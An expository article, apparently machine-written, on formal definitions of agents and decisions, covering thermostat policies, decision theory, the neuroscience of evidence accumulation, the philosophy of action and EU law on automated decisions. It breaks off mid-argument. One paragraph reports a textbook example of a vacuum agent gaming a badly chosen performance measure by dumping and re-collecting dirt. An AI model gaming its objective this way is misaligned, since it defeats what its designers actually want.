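# What counts as an agent and what counts as a decision: the broad definition and its use for animals, machines and institutions

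## What is an agent in the broadest formal sense?

In decision theory, game theory and computer science, an agent is any system that receives observations from its surroundings and selects actions in response. Each such selection is a decision. Under this definition, a person choosing lunch and a thermostat are both agents. Philosophers mostly use the word more narrowly, for a being that acts on purpose. In everyday English, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, such as a literary agent or an estate agent.

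The best-known wording comes from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A human has eyes and ears as sensors, and hands, legs and a voice as actuators. A computer program takes in keystrokes, files and network traffic, and acts by writing to a screen or sending data.

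Textbooks on decision making under uncertainty use a shorter definition, in which an agent is an entity that acts based on what it observes of its environment. Poole and Mackworth's *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* defines an agent even more briefly, as "something that acts in an environment". Its examples are a person, a robot, a dog, a worm, a lamp, a program that buys and sells, and a corporation. The lamp is the odd example, because it is hard to say what it senses beyond the position of its own switch.

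Some researchers prefer a narrower definition. In a chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reports that no definition is generally accepted and that researchers agree on little beyond the importance of autonomy. His own definition covers only computer systems that can act autonomously to meet their design objectives. The broad definition is therefore a convention. Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as" is important because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They accept that even a pocket calculator fits the definition, though describing it as an agent doesn't help anyone understand it.

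### The loop and its notation

In the formal version, O is the set of observations that the agent could receive at one step, and A is the set of actions that it could return. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call this pair the interface between an agent and its environment in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The environment is everything outside the agent's boundary that supplies its observations and that its actions affect. Their version requires at least two possible actions but only one possible observation, so a system that always receives the same observation can still qualify as an agent.

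Interaction then runs in steps. The environment supplies an observation o₁, the agent returns an action a₁, the environment supplies o₂, and so on. The sequence up to a given step is the history:

hₜ = o₁ a₁ o₂ a₂ … oₜ

A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. With H for the set of all histories,

π : H → A

If the agent may act at random, the policy gives a probability for each action instead:

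π : H → Δ(A)

Here Δ(A) stands for the set of all probability distributions over the actions. The first form is the special case of the second in which one action always has probability 1, and *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets the two out side by side. The environment has a rule of its own, which takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next observation:

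e : H × A → Δ(O)

A decision in the minimal sense is the action that π returns for the history so far, though many people would require more than that to call something a decision.

Given both rules, we can calculate the probability of any stretch of history by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the policy switches the heating on with probability 0.9 when the room is cold, and a cold room with the heating on gives a warm reading at the next step with probability 0.7. If the room starts cold, the probability of the sequence "cold, on, warm" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

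Authors share the same idea but differ over details. Some call an observation a "percept". Abel and colleagues let the agent act first, when the history is still empty. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from a numerical reward, often attach a reward to each observation, as Legg and Hutter (2007) do in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*.

The scheme is general because it fixes so little. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the definitions place no restriction on either function beyond its type, meaning what goes in and what comes out. The environment may contain much that never reaches the agent. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) give it a set of states, a rule for moving between them, and a "perceptual filter" that turns each state into what the agent receives. The observations and actions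 can also be of any kind. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) fits a language model and its user into the same interface, with the user's possible messages as the observations and the model's possible replies as the actions.

### A thermostat's policy in full

Wooldridge uses the thermostat as his example of a control system that fits the description. It is simple enough to write out completely. The thermostat receives one of two observations, cold (C) or warm (W), and returns one of two actions, heating on or heating off. Its rule is to switch the heating on after a cold reading and off after a warm one.

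The table below gives this policy for every sequence of one, two or three observations. For comparison, the last column gives the policy of a slower device that switches on only after two cold readings in a row.

| Observations so far | Ordinary thermostat | Sluggish thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| C | on | off |
| W | off | off |
| C C | on | on |
| C W | off | off |
| W C | on | off |
| W W | off | off |
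| C C C | on | on |
| C C W | off | off |
| C W C | on | off |
| C W W | off | off |
| W C C | on | on |
| W C W | off | off |
| W W C | on | off |
| W W W | off | off |

The two columns differ in four rows, in each case because of memory. The ordinary thermostat's action depends only on the latest reading, which makes it what Russell and Norvig call a simple reflex agent. The sluggish thermostat's action depends on the latest reading and the one before it.

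There are 2 sequences of readings of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three, which makes 14 rows. Each row can hold either action, independently of the rest, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 deterministic policies. Only four of these use nothing beyond the latest reading: the ordinary thermostat, a device that always heats, one that never heats, and one that heats warm rooms but not cold ones. A system that behaved according to any of the 16,384 policies would be an agent.

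The table lists only observations, but the histories in the definition above also include the agent's own actions. With actions included, 2 histories end at the first observation, 8 at the second and 32 at the third. That makes 42 rows and 2⁴², or more than four trillion, possible policies. The extra policies add no new behaviour. A thermostat that always switches on after a cold reading never meets a history in which it received "cold" and stayed off, yet its policy must still specify what to do in that case. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) explicitly requires the agent to have a response even to histories of probability zero. Each policy leaves 28 of the 42 rows unreached, and changing the responses in those rows has no observable effect. Past actions need to be in the history once the policy is random, because nobody can then work out from the observations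 alone what the agent did earlier.

The numbers grow very fast. With ten readings instead of three, the table has 2,046 rows and the number of possible policies has 616 digits. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. No physical system stores its policy as a table of that size, so a chess player must choose its moves some other way.

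### One policy, many mechanisms

A policy specifies what a system does in each situation, but not how it does it. The ordinary thermostat's column would be the same for a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit, a microchip running two lines of code, or a caretaker with a thermometer and a switch. Russell and Norvig call the policy the "agent function" and the thing that carries it out the "agent program", and they stress that the two are distinct. The function is a mathematical object that an experimenter could in principle recover from outside, by feeding the system every possible sequence of observations and recording the responses (many times over, if the system acts at random). The program is a concrete thing that runs on a particular physical device.

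Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible observations. It sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A table listing the action for every sequence of up to ten observations has 1,398,100 rows, and a three-line program can produce all of them. They compare this to printed tables of square roots, which a few lines of code in a pocket calculator made obsolete.

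Conversely, some policies have no mechanism that carries them out. Russell and Subramanian show why with chess. One can define the policy of always making the move with the best expected result against a given field of grandmasters under tournament rules. But a program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the right move long after its clock had run out, so the policy it actually carries out is to make no move and lose on time. They call a policy *feasible* for a given machine if some program on that machine produces its actions when they are due. This is a stricter requirement than computability. A program's policy also depends on the machine, so the same chess program can have a different policy on a faster computer.

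Abel and colleagues say there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy. Treating them as the same thing is a sensible simplification for a mathematician studying behaviour, and Abel and colleagues contrast it with mechanistic accounts of agency, which describe an agent's internal parts. Outside mathematics, it seems better to use "agent" for the system and "policy" for the rule that describes it, since a policy is not a physical thing and cannot break down.

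### Acting and acting well

A device that heats warm rooms and leaves cold ones alone is as much an agent as an ordinary thermostat. It looks foolish only because people assume it has a different purpose. Defining rationality requires making that purpose explicit. Russell and Norvig do this with a *performance measure*, which scores any sequence of states of the environment. For every sequence of observations, a rational agent selects the action with the highest expected score, given those observations and whatever knowledge its makers built in.

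Changing the performance measure can change which agent is rational, even if the agents stay the same. If the measure gives one point for every step at which the room is warm, the device that always heats scores at least as high as the ordinary thermostat, and probably higher. If the measure also deducts points for fuel, the thermostat scores higher in a well-insulated room. If the measure gives every outcome the same score, all 16,384 policies are rational, including the perverse one.

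A badly chosen performance measure can reward the wrong behaviour. Russell and Norvig point out that if the vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it collects in a shift, its best policy may be to clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. They advise scoring what one wants in the environment, here a clean floor, rather than the behaviour one expects to produce it. They also judge rationality by the expected score given the information the agent had, so a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner has not acted irrationally.

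The measure need not be inside the agent. Russell and Subramanian treat it as external to both agent and environment, as part of the problem facing the designer, and add that only some designs contain a representation of it. Abel and colleagues keep the same separation in their notation. Their definition of an agent contains no reward. They define reward and performance separately, and combine these definitions only in the "reinforcement learning problem", the search for the best agent in a given environment.

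### What the definition leaves out

The thermostat's column contains only the words "on" and "off". A system can have such a column without life, consciousness or intention. Legg and Hutter place no restriction on an agent's internal workings. They require only that it can produce output and take in input, which for their purposes includes a reward. Physicists have also found it useful to ignore internal workings. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026) concerns experiments in which a physical system has to act as an observer. It counts a system as an observer if the system can acquire information about another system and use it to determine later actions. The paper describes this as a functional role, and a few components of a quantum computer are candidates for it.

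The definition doesn't require learning either. A policy covers whole histories, so it can contain responses that improve with experience, but from outside that improvement is just a pattern in the table. Abel and colleagues prove that *any* agent, in any environment, has infinitely many descriptions on which it switches among other, different agents as its history grows. They take such switching to be the outward sign of learning, but it can be a weak sign. The thermostat can be correctly described as switching between two simpler agents, "always heat" after a cold reading and "never heat" after a warm one, yet few people would conclude from this that it learns.

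A thermostat's policy contains no explicit goal, such as "keep the room comfortable". Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents Situated in Environments*, say that a thermostat does have preferences, but that these are embedded in it, and that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. They call agents with preferences or goals "purposive" and group the rest together as "nature". They regard treating a given agent as purposive as a modelling assumption that suits some applications and not others. For example, it may be appropriate for a drug-sniffing dog but not for a dog that is only part of the scenery.

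The formal definition also leaves open which side of an interaction is the agent and which is the environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that its definitions of the two are symmetric, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The room can therefore be called the agent, receiving "on" or "off" from the thermostat and returning "cold" or "warm". The person who draws the boundary chooses which side to call the agent, based on which side interests them.

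Other definitions restore some of the missing conditions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a technical standard that describes an AI agent as an automated entity that responds to its environment and acts "to achieve its goals". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent as a combination of goals, a memory, an interface with the environment and a "policy generator", which produces ways of acting rather than following one fixed program. This definition is deliberately restrictive and excludes a thermostat with two fixed rules and no memory.

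### The use of so thin a notion

Russell and Subramanian give three reasons for starting with behaviour alone. It lets researchers treat planning and reasoning as means to finding the right thing to do. It accommodates those who think systems can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. It also gives some freedom in where to draw the boundaries between a system and its parts.

The broad definition also helps in working out which policy is best. To find the policy with the highest expected score, a theorist has to search a set of policies that includes bad ones. If the definition of an agent required sensible pursuit of a goal, the perverse thermostat would be excluded before the comparison began. Decision theory therefore works from the options and a way of valuing their outcomes, and need not specify whether the chooser is a person, a firm or a machine.

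Game theory benefits similarly from being able to vary the player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Over a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited powers of calculation defect every time in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. The result depends on the limit to the players' memory, and the proof doesn't require deciding whether an automaton wants anything.

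In reinforcement learning, the definition of an agent is broad because it has to cover a wide range of problems. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses the single stream of actions and observations to avoid the common assumptions that experience comes in separate episodes and that each observation reveals the full state of the environment. Legg and Hutter want to place everything from simple adaptive systems to AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run, on one scale of performance averaged over a very wide range of environments. Because these systems differ so much, Legg and Hutter can assume only that each one turns a history into an action.

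## What counts as a decision?

On the minimal definition, a decision is the action that a policy returns for the history so far. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks. The tap is an observation, the kick is an action and a rule connects them, so the kick counts as a decision, although most people would say that the patient didn't decide anything.

They might say so for different reasons. The patient had no alternative to kicking, weighed no options and formed no intention to kick, and the result mattered little. Decision theorists, neuroscientists, philosophers and lawyers have each treated one or more of these missing elements as necessary for a decision, often without defining the word. Bergstra (2018), in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking*, complains that the overwhelming majority of papers on decision making take the meaning of the phrase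 for granted.

### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theory starts from a set of alternatives. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage built decision problems out of states of the world, which the decider doesn't control and may not know, and consequences, which the decider cares about. An act is then a function that gives a consequence for every state:

f : S → C

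Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must do something with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

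In a decision table, each row is an act and each column is a way the world might be. To decide is to pick a row without knowing which column is true. A knee-jerk reflex is not a decision, because its table would have only one row.

An act in this sense need not be something anyone can do. With six consequences and two states, there are 6² = 36 functions from states to consequences, and Savage's axioms require the cook to have preferences among all of them. One of the 36 produces a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. The mathematics doesn't identify which acts are available, so the theory needs a separate list of them.

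Savage's acts also cover more than decisions in the minimal sense, because an act assigns a consequence to every state. Each column of the thermostat's table is a function from readings to "on" or "off". It becomes an act once we add the consequences of heating or not heating the room in each state. An engineer who chooses between the ordinary thermostat and the sluggish one therefore makes a decision in Savage's sense, whereas the thermostat's switching on a cold morning is one entry in a column that somebody has already chosen. Savage accepted the extreme version of this idea, that in principle a person has only one decision to make, which is how to live, and everything afterwards carries out the plan. He thought this wildly impractical and applied his theory to smaller problems.

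Influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed around 1980, show the same ingredients as a network. An oval usually stands for an uncertain quantity, a rectangle for a decision and a diamond for the value of the result. Arrows into an oval show what the quantity depends on, and a table gives its probabilities. Arrows into a rectangle show what the decider will know at the time. The rectangle has no table, because the analyst has yet to find the rule with the highest expected value. If a heating decision has one incoming arrow, from a sensor that reads "cold" or "warm", the analyst compares four rules, which are the four policies that use only the latest reading.

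Once the analyst writes in one of those rules, the rectangle behaves exactly like an oval whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. So the same thermostat can be a decision in its designer's diagram and an ordinary quantity in a diagram that a householder uses to estimate next winter's fuel bill.

### Options for a system that could not do otherwise

A thermostat's wiring makes it switch the heating on when it reads a low temperature. Similarly, a chess program's code, its starting data and the position determine its move. It isn't obvious what it means to say that such a system had an option.

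On the usual account, an option is an alternative in a model. We take a description of the situation, change the action to something other than what the system will do, keep everything that doesn't depend on the action the same, and work out what follows. "If the heating had stayed off, the room would have stayed cold" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened. It can be true even if the thermostat's wiring guaranteed that the heating would come on.

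An observer can work out what would happen if a thermostat acted differently, but the thermostat itself doesn't do this. A typical chess program does, by trying legal moves on an internal copy of the board, evaluating the resulting positions and playing the move that scores best. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) make this kind of modelling a condition of agency. They require an agent to build a model of its world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

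Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5. Walking therefore scores −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, and its expected utility is

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

If the bus has a higher expected utility than −3, the rational choice is the bus. For each action, the agent makes a fresh copy of its model in which it represents itself as performing that action. Deliberating this way doesn't require an open future. Adlam and colleagues place their agents in a deterministic universe to keep the argument simple, but they say their conception also allows for chance. Because deliberation requires this copying and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, they conclude that a purely quantum system couldn't deliberate.

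Scott Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild offer a way of talking about options that doesn't require the agent to have a model. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021) they describe an agent as a set of ways it could be. A frame consists of this set A, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that gives a possible world for every pairing:

A × E → W

For a heating controller that uses only the current temperature, the frame could look like this.

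| Way the controller could be | Room cold | Room warm |
|---|---|---|
| Always heats | cold, on | warm, on |
| Never heats | cold, off | warm, off |
| Ordinary thermostat | cold, on | warm, off |
| Perverse thermostat | cold, off | warm, on |

The agent can *ensure* something if at least one row makes it true in every column. The agent *controls* something if it can ensure both that thing and its opposite. This controller controls whether the heating is on, because its rows include "always heats" and "never heats". It doesn't control whether the room was cold to begin with.

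We can also use the frame to define observation without referring to sensors. The controller observes whether the room is cold if, for any two rows, some row matches one of them when the room is cold and the other when it is warm. The four rows above meet this condition. If we delete both thermostat rows, the controller still controls the heating but no longer observes the temperature. If we keep only the ordinary thermostat row, the controller controls nothing.

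Much therefore depends on which rows the frame includes. Someone asking what a particular thermostat could do as it is wired may include one row, while someone asking what a programmable controller could do may include all four. The definitions determine what follows from a set of possibilities, but whoever draws up the frame has to justify the set.

Abram Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* that counterfactuals become harder when an agent has to reason about itself. A person playing a video game is outside the game and can treat it as a function of the buttons pressed, but an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Its action is a fact about that world, so a good enough description of the world already implies which action the agent will take.

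Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", and then takes the note with the larger payoff. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The trouble arises as follows:

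1. Suppose the agent found a proof of P. It would take the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because in ordinary logic "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent does not take the 10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P" can also prove P.

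A proof of P therefore exists. If the agent's search reaches that proof first, the agent takes the $5 and forgoes the $10.

The mistake is to treat "if I took the 10" as an ordinary logical conditional. A proper counterfactual would vary the act and hold other things fixed, but it is unclear what to hold fixed when the act follows from the agent's own program. Demski and Garrabrant leave this unsolved. Most chess programs avoid the problem because they model the board and not themselves. Adlam and colleagues describe an agent that represents itself, and they simply assume that its action can vary from copy to copy while the rest of the model stays the same.

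### Weighing evidence up to a threshold

Neuroscientists often define a decision by the process that leads to it. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, define it as a deliberative process that ends in commitment to a proposition, and compare it to a jury weighing evidence before reaching a verdict. In their scheme, a *decision variable* combines the evidence so far with prior probabilities and the value of each outcome. A *decision rule* determines when to stop and which alternative to commit to.

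The simplest version with repeated observations is the sequential probability ratio test. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂, each observation e receives a weight:

w = log [ P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂) ]

The decider adds up the weights and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. Bounds of log 19 and −log 19 keep both kinds of error to about 5%, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands tails 60% of the time. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly to decide which it is. The odds in favour of the heads coin start at 1 to 1. Each head multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Seven more heads than tails gives odds of 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, which is below the threshold of 19 for deciding. Eight more gives 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, so the decision comes at a lead of eight.

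Eight heads in a row would be enough, and so would 20 heads and 12 tails. Because the coin is only slightly biased, building up this lead takes about 37 tosses on average. The error rate is a little under 4%, since the eighth step raises the odds well above 19. A higher threshold would make errors rarer and decisions slower. Gold and Shadlen's example is harder, because it compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time. Each head then adds only 0.182 to the total, so even an unbroken run of heads must reach 17 before the total passes log 19.

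Brains seem to do something similar. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes work on monkeys that report a judgement by moving their eyes. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the cortex, represent the accumulating evidence and reach about the same firing rate each time just before the monkey responds. Researchers therefore suggested that areas further along apply a threshold to this activity.

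In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, researchers looked for the moment when an animal commits to a choice. They recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and striatum of rats that were judging pulses of sound. The sounds dominated the activity at first, and later the brain's own dynamics did. The researchers proposed that the rat commits to its choice at this switch, and they estimated the time of the switch in every trial. Only pulses before the switch affected the rat's choice. The estimated time varied widely and did not simply follow the start of the sounds or the rat's response, so the proposal could easily have failed this test.

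A knee jerk involves no such accumulation. However, the sluggish thermostat, which switches on only after two cold readings in a row, meets the formal description because it keeps a tally and acts when the tally reaches a threshold. Gold and Shadlen use "deliberation" to mean only that the decision variable can take in several sources of information over time. They also discuss signal detection theory, in which a decider compares a single observation with a criterion. This is very close to what an ordinary thermostat does, so their distinction between decisions and reflexes is less sharp than the comparison with a jury suggests.

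### Control and competing goals

In *Grounding cognition*, Bechtel and Bich (2021) look for decisions in how organisms regulate themselves. They distinguish production mechanisms, which do the body's work, from control mechanisms, which adjust that work to current conditions. A control mechanism makes a decision when it measures conditions, evaluates the alternatives by a norm and selects one.

Bechtel and Bich's minimal example is an allosteric enzyme, a single molecule with two binding sites. When another molecule attaches to the sensory site, the enzyme changes shape, which alters how fast the other site catalyses a reaction. They argue that the norm is built into the enzyme's structure and not merely read in by a theorist, because the organism makes and repairs the enzyme, and the enzyme's activity helps keep the organism alive. The example fits their general definition rather loosely,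 since the definition refers to integrating information from multiple sources and the enzyme has only one sensory site.

Bechtel and Bich distinguish such decisions from reflexes on the grounds that a control mechanism's response depends on settings that other control mechanisms can change, so the same mechanism can make different decisions on different occasions. This excludes a completely fixed connection, but not the knee jerk, which a patient can strengthen by clenching their hands. A thermostat also has an adjustable setting, but it differs from the enzyme because a factory and a householder set its norm, and switching the heating on does nothing to maintain the thermostat. Huang, Bich and Bechtel (2021), in *Model organisms for studying decision-making*, extend the same approach to jellyfish, worms and lampreys, and find decision mechanisms distributed through the body, with no single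 mechanism that controls the rest.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* is stricter and requires that nothing has settled the answer beforehand. Its model case is a judge passing sentence. If the law prescribes a reduction of 25% for three mitigating factors and 30% for four, the judge only calculates, and whoever wrote the rules did the deliberating. Maximising expected utility is also calculation once the utilities are set. Under this account, the procedure that Adlam and colleagues require is therefore mere calculation and does not qualify as a decision.

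On this model, an agent deliberates only when it has several goals that together don't determine what to do. Suppose a lion approaches a grazing gazelle. Natural selection has equipped the gazelle to feed when hungry and to run from predators, but perhaps not with a rule for this degree of hunger and this distance from the lion. Whatever the gazelle then does resolves the conflict between these goals, and that is its decision.

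A rock balanced on a precipice also goes one way or the other when the wind picks up. According to the paper, Newton's laws had already determined the rock's fall, whereas natural selection had not determined the gazelle's response. This does not fully separate the two cases, because the laws of physics apply to gazelles as well, and the paper accepts that some sensory input always tips the balance. The difference must be that "it put safety before food" explains the gazelle's behaviour better than any explanation from natural selection alone. If biologists discovered an inherited rule for trading hunger against distance, the gazelle would no longer count as deciding, even though its behaviour would be the same.

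### Does the brain have a decision stage?

Tom James, a cognitive neuroscientist at Indiana University, doubts that deciding is a separate process. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, he criticises the picture in which the brain senses, then decides, then acts. He argues that laboratory tasks encourage this picture because the subject waits for a stimulus and responds, with no way to act on the stimulus in the meantime.

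Ordering a meal fits the sequence only roughly. The diner reads the menu, thinks and points to a dish, but along the way their eyes make dozens of movements, each selecting one of many places to look. Their trunk muscles also keep adjusting to the weight of the moving arm. In a related argument, Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that animals interacting with their surroundings in real time need to be able to specify possible actions, value them, select among them and even carry them out in parallel.

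James also makes the more radical claim that decisions do not cause actions. He argues that neural mechanisms cause both, which is why the two go together. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, he compares a decision to an object's centre of mass, a useful abstraction that cannot push anything. He also describes a wall-following robot with a few simple sensory and motor modules. It appears to have a strategy, though nobody gave it a decision-making system. On the minimal definition the robot decides at every step, because that definition concerns its policy rather than the mechanism James is discussing.

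James's case against separate stages seems stronger than his case against causation. The rat recordings fit the idea that no single part of the brain makes the decision, since the switch appeared in the frontal cortex and striatum together. They also suggest that commitment happens at a particular time and has consequences. His argument against causation depends on treating decisions as nonphysical. Someone who identifies the decision with the neural switch can agree with James that there is no separate stage and still hold that the decision causes the movement.

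### Settling what to do

Many philosophers of action reserve the word "decision" for a mental action. Alfred Mele, in *Deciding to Act* (2000), takes deciding to be the momentary mental action of forming an intention, which settles a question that was open for the agent. When he unlocks his office door in the morning, for example, he does so intentionally but doesn't decide to, because he acts from habit and has no open question to settle. Richard Holton gives a similar account of choice in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He stresses that people can choose without first judging which option is best, and argues that this kind of choice is compatible with determinism.

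On this view, deciding and acting can each occur without the other. A person can spend a morning acting intentionally without deciding anything, or can decide on Monday to resign on Friday, then fall ill on Wednesday and not resign. The minimal sense has no natural way to describe Monday's decision, because it identifies a decision with an output to the environment, and there may be no such output on Monday.

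Deciding *to* do something also differs from deciding *that* something is so. The person with the bent coin decides that it favours heads, which is a conclusion about the world, whereas Mele's account is about deciding to do something. Gold and Shadlen connect the two when they suggest that, if a course of action has to follow, the decision may be best thought of as the intention to pursue it.

### Decisions with a public result

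Bergstra, a computer scientist writing about organisations, defines a decision as an event outside the mind. At a particular time and place, a decider acting in some role produces an *outcome*, which is a storable statement, such as a written permission, that others may then put into effect. Any changes that follow are the decision's *effects*, but there may be none. A decision must end a period of indecision, however short, but it need not involve deliberation.

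Bergstra then excludes three things that most people would call decisions. Selecting from a fixed menu is a choice, and voting is a mechanism for making a choice. Working out how to act and immediately doing it, as drivers do all the time, is "action determination". If a search committee picks a candidate from a list and advises a higher body, only the higher body's appointment is a decision. Bergstra acknowledges that, on this definition, much of the literature on decision making is about choice. Savage's cook would also be choosing rather than deciding.

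James uses the same two words almost the other way round. For him, a decision is a private mental phenomenon, while a choice always involves an observable action. People can therefore disagree about whether a system "really decides" only because they define the word differently, so it helps to ask which of these events the speaker means.

European law has had to settle what counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that article in a dispute over a credit score.

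The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose after a lender refused OQ a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan, by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

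The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law if only the lender counted as deciding. People are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have to provide it, and the lender could not because it didn't have the information. The court also noted that the score normally determines whether and how the lender will make a contract.

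The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be a decision. According to the ruling, as quoted by Michalsons, this applies only if the third party draws "strongly" on the score when establishing, implementing or terminating a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exception allowed the practice.

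Whether SCHUFA's calculation counts as a decision thus depends on what somebody else does with the result. If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that follows it and to a bank that ignores it, SCHUFA makes a decision only in the first case, even though its computer does the same thing in both. This makes sense for a law that protects people from the effects of automation, but it would be a strange result in neuroscience.

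### Four test cases

The table below applies these accounts to a knee jerk, a thermostat's switching, a chess program's move and a committee's vote. Most of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since few of these authors discuss all four cases. The chess program searches ahead and plays the move with the best estimated result. The committee votes on a proposal by show of hands, and the question is whether the committee as a whole decides.

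| A decision requires | Knee jerk | Thermostat | Chess program | Committee's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action returned by a policy (minimal sense) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Several available acts, or a rule left open (decision theory) | only if the analyst leaves the response open | only if the analyst leaves the rule open | yes | yes |
| Comparison of alternatives in the system's own model | no | no | yes | yes, if the committee compares outcomes |
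| Evidence weighed up to a threshold | no | borderline; closer if it tallies readings | yes, if search results count as evidence | yes, like a jury's verdict |
| Selection by an organism's control mechanism | yes, if other mechanisms can adjust it | no | no | unclear |
| Competing goals that leave the answer open | no | no | no, it maximises a fixed score | yes, unless the result is a foregone conclusion |
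| An intention that settles an open question | no | no | only if programs have intentions | only if groups have intentions |
| A recorded outcome, excluding choices and votes | no | no | no, it selects from a menu | no |
| Automated processing with significant effects on a person (Article 22) | no | no | no | no, because people cast the votes |

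## Does the definition make everything an agent?

Almost every physical object responds in some way to what happens to it, and so fits the minimal definition. The obvious objection is that if everything is an agent, calling something an agent gives no information about it. Four examples show how little an object has to do to qualify.

| Object | Observations | Actions | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
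| Pocket calculator | key presses | showing a number | show the answer to the sum |
| Light switch | flicks up or down | passing or blocking current | pass current after a downward flick |
| Rock on a slope | pushes | rolling or staying put | roll after a hard enough push |
| Broken thermostat | cold or warm | heating on or off | always on |

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig describe the calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =". The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), says one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so whenever it believes we want it to. On this description, flicking the switch is how we tell it what we want. The broken thermostat only ever returns one of its two possible actions, but the definition doesn't require an agent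 to use both.

Still, a property that everything has can be useful. Every physical object has a mass, and mass is a useful notion because masses differ. Policies differ too, and we can learn a lot about an object from a full description of its policy. The objection does show that calling something an agent in the minimal sense is about as informative as saying it has a mass. Anyone who wants the word "agent" to distinguish squirrels from rocks has to add a condition.

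### Adding a goal

A goal is the natural condition to add, since squirrels pursue things and rocks don't. But every object still qualifies if having a goal only means behaving in the best possible way by some standard, because we can always write a standard to fit the object's behaviour.

Say the broken thermostat receives the readings cold, warm, warm and heats each time. Its history, including the last action, is

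h* = cold, on, warm, on, warm, on

With two possible readings and two possible actions at each step, there are 4³ = 64 histories of this length. We now define a utility function that gives 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to the other 63:

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and 0 otherwise

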